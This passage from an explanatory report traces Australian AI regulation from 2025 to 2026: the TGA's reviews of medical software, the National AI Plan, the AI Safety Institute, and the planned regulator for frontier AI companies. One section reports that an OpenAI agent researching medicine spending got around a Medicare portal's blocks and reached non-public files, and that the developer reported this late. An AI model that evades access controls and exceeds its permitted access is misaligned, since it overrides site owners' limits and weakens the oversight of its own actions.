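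Since the report, the TGA has mostly gathered information. It surveyed suppliers from October to December 2025 and received 24 responses, then surveyed users until February 2026. The TGA's *Digital Mental Health Tools User Survey* (2026) received responses from 42 consumers and 79 professional users. Among consumers, 78% thought someone should check or approve the tools before release. Sixteen professionals had seen or experienced an adverse event involving a tool, so the concern has a basis in real events. But because the respondents were volunteers, the figures cannot show how common harm is.

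The agency also set up a group of 20 experts, which had met for three workshops by July 2026. Another TGA survey, *Digital mental health tools*, went to accredited service providers and closed on 7 August. At that point, more than a year after calling for urgent review, the TGA was still developing options for changing the rules and had not yet put them to the public.

### Guidance, enforcement and the promised consultations

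The other five findings called for better guidance and enforcement, and the TGA has done the most on guidance. It had found that its website was badly organised and hard to search, with too little information for patients and clinicians, and has since restructured its software pages. In February 2026 it released guidance on AI-based medical devices. Mallesons' *New TGA guidance on the regulation of AI-based software medical devices* (2026) says this covers melanoma apps, programs that predict patient outcomes and chatbots that triage patients.

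The TGA wanted guidance on adaptive AI, among other things, "as expeditiously as possible". Regulators usually assess a fixed version of a device, and the manufacturer must report significant changes. If a model changes during use, it is hard to tell when a significant change has happened, and repeated reassessment would be slow and expensive.

The TGA's answer is the pre-approved change control plan, in which a manufacturer describes future updates and how it will test them. The Medical Republic's *TGA giving AI updates a longer leash* gives the example of adding an Android version of an app. For that change, a device in Class III, the highest class, would need a new application, while one in Class IIb or below could use a plan. The plans allow only predefined, low-risk changes. They are better suited to a melanoma checker that its manufacturer retrains every six months than to a model that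 keeps learning by itself.

Progress on training data is less clear. The TGA wanted guidance for developers who use open datasets or software of unknown origin, because they may be unable to verify the data's accuracy. According to RegASK's *Australia TGA Updates Guidance on AI-Enabled Medical Device Software*, the February guidance requires manufacturers who validate a device with synthetic data to document why they used it and how they generated it. This addresses a narrower problem, since manufacturers who generate synthetic data know its origin.

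The TGA begins enforcement with education and voluntary compliance, and can move on to warning letters, removal from the ARTG, fines and prosecution. It prioritises cases involving severe harm, many affected consumers, public attention or a poor compliance history. Education may not be enough, since Harradine acknowledged that many software devices still did not comply with the 2021 reforms despite education and extended transition periods.

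In July 2026 the TGA had two further reviews planned. One would check decision support software whose suppliers had claimed the exemption. The other, still being scoped, concerned health chatbots. Harradine cited a test in which language models alone identified the right condition in 95% of cases, but people using them did so in less than 35%. The TGA wants suppliers of chatbots with medical device functions to remove those functions or register the product. This could bring some widely used AI products under device law for the first time.

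The TGA had promised targeted consultations on regulatory changes during 2025 and 2026. The mental health surveys and expert workshops partly meet that promise. Harradine's presentation also listed public consultations on legal definitions and on advertising and labelling, but these were still to come. A month later, Duffy told the August conference that the TGA did not intend to introduce any new regulations or legislation, only refinements. It is therefore unclear how far the agency will go in redefining manufacturer, sponsor and supply, or in deciding who is responsible for an AI system's output.

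## 2025 to 2026: from existing regulators to a planned regulator for frontier AI companies

When the TGA gave the government its report in December 2024, ministers were still considering ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI. A year later they had chosen to rely on existing laws and regulators. In 2026 they partly changed course again and announced national AI standards in law. After an OpenAI agent got into a government health portal, they then announced a regulator for the companies that build the most advanced models.

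### How the government came to prefer existing regulators

In May 2025, Tim Ayres replaced Ed Husic, the guardrails' main sponsor, as industry and science minister. Henry Fraser (2026), a legal academic at the Queensland University of Technology, wrote that the process "evaporated" with that reshuffle. The timing is consistent with his account, but official advice was also moving against a general AI law.

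The Productivity Commission had wanted the guardrails only as a fallback, and its final inquiry report, *Harnessing data and digital technology*, described technology-specific regulation as a last resort. The Commission's reasons were largely economic. It thought AI would probably raise labour productivity by about 4.3% over the next decade, though with considerable uncertainty, and it feared that badly designed rules would slow adoption. The report came after the National AI Plan, which it refers to, and endorsed the choice the government had already made.

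According to Fraser, Treasury's consumer law review similarly reported in October 2025 that existing law was basically fit to deal with AI. The government accepted that Australians have the same protections for AI products as for traditional ones, and promised to consult the states and territories about minor clarifications.

The government ruled out a text and data mining exception to copyright law, which would have let developers train models on copyrighted works without permission. The Attorney-General's Department then consulted creators and technology companies on licensing, the copyright status of AI-generated material, and cheaper ways to enforce rights, such as a small claims forum. In April 2026 the government was still considering their answers.

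The consumer, health and therapeutic goods reviews all found existing law largely adequate. But each examined a single field, so even together they could not show whether anyone was responsible for a general-purpose model before a company turned it into a product.

### The National AI Plan

The government released the plan on 2 December 2025. Its safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe*, left each agency and regulator responsible for finding and dealing with AI harms in its own field. The TGA was therefore responsible for AI harms involving medical devices.

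The chapter lists the TGA's review among the government's actions on AI harms, but contains no commitment to act on any of the review's 14 findings or to give the agency new powers. It also describes the health department's parallel review as still under way, although the department had published its final report in July. The government was using the reviews more as evidence of work on AI than as a list of changes to make.

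The main new body was the AI Safety Institute, which Ayres and Charlton had announced in November 2025 in *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*. It works on what the government calls "upstream risks", which come from how companies build and train models, and "downstream harms", which people experience when someone uses a system. For example, the Institute might test how often a language model invents drug interactions. The TGA would still decide whether a medical product built on that model was safe enough to supply.

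Under the plan, regulators report gaps in their laws to the Institute, which advises them and ministers. The Institute cannot order a company to do anything. In its April 2026 reply to a Senate inquiry, the Australian Government (2026) stated that the Institute "will not be a regulator". The government gave the Institute $29.8 million over four years from 2025–26, and $7.9 million a year from 2029–30.

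By July 2026 the Institute had started testing the safety of frontier systems and finished a project with the Gradient Institute on the risks of AI agents interacting. It had also set up research partnerships with CSIRO, the national science agency.

### What ministers said about the guardrails

The government no longer wanted the ten guardrails, but ministers said almost nothing about the change, and the plan's safety chapter does not mention the guardrails.

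The Senate inquiry's committee called in November 2024 for new economy-wide legislation to regulate high-risk uses of AI, according to iTnews' *Gov should regulate 'high-risk' uses of AI, inquiry finds*. The Parliament of Australia's *Final report* of that inquiry shows that the committee also wanted the law to list general-purpose models explicitly as high-risk. The government did not reply until 1 April 2026. It answered these recommendations together with several others by describing existing laws and the Institute. It did not say whether it accepted or rejected a dedicated law, and it again left out the guardrails.

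The ACC, an association of in-house lawyers, wrote that the government had "officially abandoned" the guardrails when it released the plan. That is a fair reading of the policy, but it is the association's conclusion, not a minister's statement. Fraser's description, that the government dropped them "with almost no explanation", is closer to the official record. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute counted more than 300 responses to the consultation.

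Fraser also objected that the government never acknowledged contradicting itself. In 2024 the industry department had said the regulatory system was not fit to handle the distinct risks of AI, and in 2025 ministers described the same laws as strong. The reviews completed between those statements partly support the ministers' view of consumer and health law, but they don't resolve the department's concern about developers further up the supply chain.

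### The argument over sector regulators

The government's first argument for relying on existing regulators is their expertise. It wrote in the plan that agencies and regulators "remain best placed" to assess how people use AI in their sectors. The TGA's work on digital scribes supports this, because distinguishing a program that takes notes from one that suggests diagnoses requires knowledge of both device law and medical practice. A general AI regulator would have had to acquire that knowledge.

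Ministers also argued that targeted changes let them respond quickly. In August 2024, for instance, the government amended the Criminal Code, without needing a general AI law, to make clear that offences for sharing sexual material without consent cover material made with AI. The Productivity Commission's older argument about duplication still applied.

Support for one part of this approach, the Institute, extended beyond industry. Joseph Mitchell of the Australian Council of Trade Unions called it "a vital tool for all regulators", Cyber Daily reported, but he was not welcoming the loss of the guardrails.

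Fraser's main complaint was delay. The Attorney-General had promised a second round of privacy consultation in 2024, and a royal commission had recommended rules for automated government decisions in July 2023. Neither reform was complete three years after the royal commission reported. The TGA's slow progress on mental health tools fits the same pattern. But by Fraser's own account, the guardrails also took two and a half years of consultation and expert advice, and they never became law. The evidence doesn't show that a standalone act would have been faster.

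The objection about gaps between sectors is stronger. Some digital scribes, for instance, fall outside device law, and there are no economy-wide guardrails to cover them. The government said it would "not hesitate to intervene" if more regulation proved necessary, and that regulators would report gaps to the Institute. This could work only if a minister then changes the law. Fraser doubted that the Institute had enough money for all its tasks.

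General-purpose models are the hardest case for sector regulation, because a developer may never intend any of the uses that a sector regulator controls. Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, nearly conceded this in a 2026 speech. He separated near-term work, such as consumer protection and regulation, from frontier risks that nobody can yet fully demonstrate. He warned that by the time the evidence is undeniable, it may be too late to get ahead of those risks. The Productivity Commission, by contrast, had preferred in 2024 to wait until real risks emerged. Charlton's reasoning supported both an institute that tests models early and giving someone the power to act on the results, but the plan gave no one that power.

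### New standards and priorities in July 2026

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced on 15 July 2026 that the government would put national AI standards into law. Information Age reported that in his speech he called it "only natural" that the response so far had been "issue-by-issue, sector by sector". Kimberlee Weatherall, who co-directs a centre on AI governance at the University of Sydney, told the publication that she was not surprised by the change, because voluntary standards "aren't doing a lot".

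In the accompanying release, *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton promised clear rules for large data centres. Operators would have to underwrite new power supply, pay their full connection costs and use water efficiently. They also promised that no company should use Australian creative works to train AI without the artist's control. An Office of AI opened the same day in the prime minister's department to speed up the work.

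The law firm Baker McKenzie saw the speech as a shift away from the voluntary guidance and targeted amendments of the December plan. The method did change, since the government now wanted a single national framework in legislation. But most of the detail concerned data centres and copyright, and little of it would have affected a hospital buying a diagnostic program.

Ministers turned to consumers on 20 July. Rowland, Wells and colleagues, in *AI Consumer safety priorities*, set out five priorities:

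- **Duty of care:** the communications minister would legislate a digital duty of care, requiring AI companies to design for safety and act on potential harms in advance.
- **Privacy:** the Attorney-General would consult on further changes to privacy law.
- **Work:** the employment minister would take up AI safety through a forum of government, employers and unions.
- **Consumer law:** the assistant minister for competition would examine risks such as retailers using surveillance to set prices, and AI agents that buy things for people.
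- **Government decisions:** the Attorney-General would develop a framework for automated decision-making by federal agencies.

Fraser pointed out that most of these were old commitments. The government had promised a digital duty of care in late 2024, for example. He also found it odd to make consumer risks a priority so soon after Treasury had found consumer law adequate. Both can be true if the law works in general but has specific gaps, though ministers did not explain it that way.

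None of the five priorities deals with therapeutic goods, and the health minister was not among the ministers who issued them. The duty of care could still cover a mental health app that device law excludes, depending on how the government drafts it.

### The Medicare portal breach

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI model reached the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal linked to Australia's public health insurance scheme, while researching public spending on medicines. It was working as an agent, carrying out a task by itself over several steps. The website blocked it, but it got around the blocks and reached public and non-public files, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). Albanese said the model obtained no personal details. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the data was aggregated and had since become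 public.

According to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026), OpenAI did not tell the government until September, when it wrote to a generic inbox that staff checked once a day. The model was a prototype still in training.

Although the portal held health statistics, the TGA would have had no obvious role in preventing the breach. Nobody had supplied the model as a medical product, and it caused the breach before its developer had released it. The incident therefore supports the objection that sector regulators can miss risks from general-purpose models. It is weaker evidence about medical AI, because no patient was using the system and device law was never meant to apply to it.

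Parliament had set up a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in August. The committee wrote to Albanese on 12 October with early advice that the government should place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the inquiry the company would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents.

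### Six duties for frontier AI companies

On 10 November Albanese announced six duties for frontier AI companies and a regulator that could impose significant penalties. The government defines frontier AI companies as developers of the most technologically advanced models. It also accepted all 18 recommendations of a separate review of the breach. One was to consider requiring companies to report AI safety incidents within a set time, and another was to examine a possible criminal offence of "failure to prevent".

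The table compares the six duties with the 2024 guardrails. The government has not published its own comparison, so the matches are based on reading the two sets of proposals side by side.

| Duty announced in 2026 | Nearest guardrail from 2024 | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Keep security controls during development and deployment | Data governance and security | The guardrail also covered the quality and origin of data |
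| Manage serious model risks | Risk management | The guardrail covered all risks of a high-risk system |
| Allow independent evaluation | Testing; conformity assessment | The 2024 proposal left open who would do the assessment |
| Report incidents quickly to the government | Sharing information along the supply chain | The guardrail had deployers report failures to developers |
| Publish safety and security frameworks | Accountability process | Similar |
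| Comply with updated standards as technology changes | No direct match | New as a separate duty |

The guardrails and the 2026 plan differ most in who would have to comply. The guardrails covered developers and deployers of AI for high-risk uses, as well as developers of general-purpose models. The 2026 plan targets companies based on how advanced their models are, regardless of how people use them. A small firm that trains its own melanoma checker and a clinic that uses it would both have had duties under the guardrails, but would almost certainly fall outside the new plan.

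The new plan also has no equivalent of the guardrails on human oversight, telling people about AI, contesting outcomes or keeping records. Device law only loosely matched the first three, so the largest gaps in the TGA's comparison would remain. A patient would gain no new right to know that AI had assessed her mole, or to have a person look at it again.

The plan could help more with medical products built on another company's frontier model, because the model's developer may have no duties to the TGA. The plan would require that developer to manage serious risks and allow outside evaluation. But the announced duties do not require it to give the product's maker information about training data, which the maker may need to show that the product is safe.

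The government has not yet said how advanced a model must be to be covered, or which risks count as serious. In 2024 the industry department asked whether to use a threshold for computing power, and the same question arises under the new plan.

Enforcement against overseas companies is another difficulty. Anna-Maria Arabia, chief executive of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, argued that the regulator would be effective only if Australia joined the frontier AI supply chain, partly by attracting model training. So's *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (2026) reported that she saw copyright licensing as the main barrier to this. However, the government plans to apply the standards to every frontier company that wants to operate in Australia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Australia To Launch AI Safety Regulator After OpenAI's Breach of Government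 Portal* (2026). Access to Australian customers would give the regulator some leverage even over companies that train their models elsewhere.

### How the new regulator would work with the TGA

The government does not appear to have published anything on how the new regulator would work with the TGA or other sector regulators. White reported in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that the regulator would coordinate with the AI Safety Institute. Marles said the duties aimed to increase cooperation between agencies, but White's examples were all cybersecurity bodies, such as the Australian Signals Directorate.

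The two regulators' work could overlap. If a frontier AI company promoted its chatbot as a way to diagnose skin conditions, the company would be both a device manufacturer under the Therapeutic Goods Act and a frontier AI company under the new law. If the chatbot then told many people with melanoma that their moles were harmless, the company might have to report adverse events to the TGA and a safety incident to the new regulator. Ministers have not announced a rule on which law would take precedence, although in 2024 the industry department proposed one for an AI act.

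### What is law so far

As of early December 2026, the government had announced the six duties and the regulator, but Parliament had not legislated for either. According to So, the duties would go into the same legislation as the July standards on data centres and copyright. In July ministers expected to legislate those standards in early 2027, but Baker McKenzie understood that the bill would only be introduced then. On 10 November the government gave no date for introducing the duties and said it would consult further before releasing details. It has not published penalty amounts or an estimate of compliance costs.

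The joint select committee issued its final report in late November, with more than 40 recommendations. The committee noted the proposed regulator and called for a permanent parliamentary committee to monitor AI, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. It also wanted a risk-based framework focused on transparency, accountability and human oversight, according to an Asana executive in Dynamic Business' *Data, deepfakes and skills gaps*. Depending on its details, such a framework could restore some of the patient protections lost with the guardrails. The recommendations are not binding, and the government has yet to decide which to adopt.
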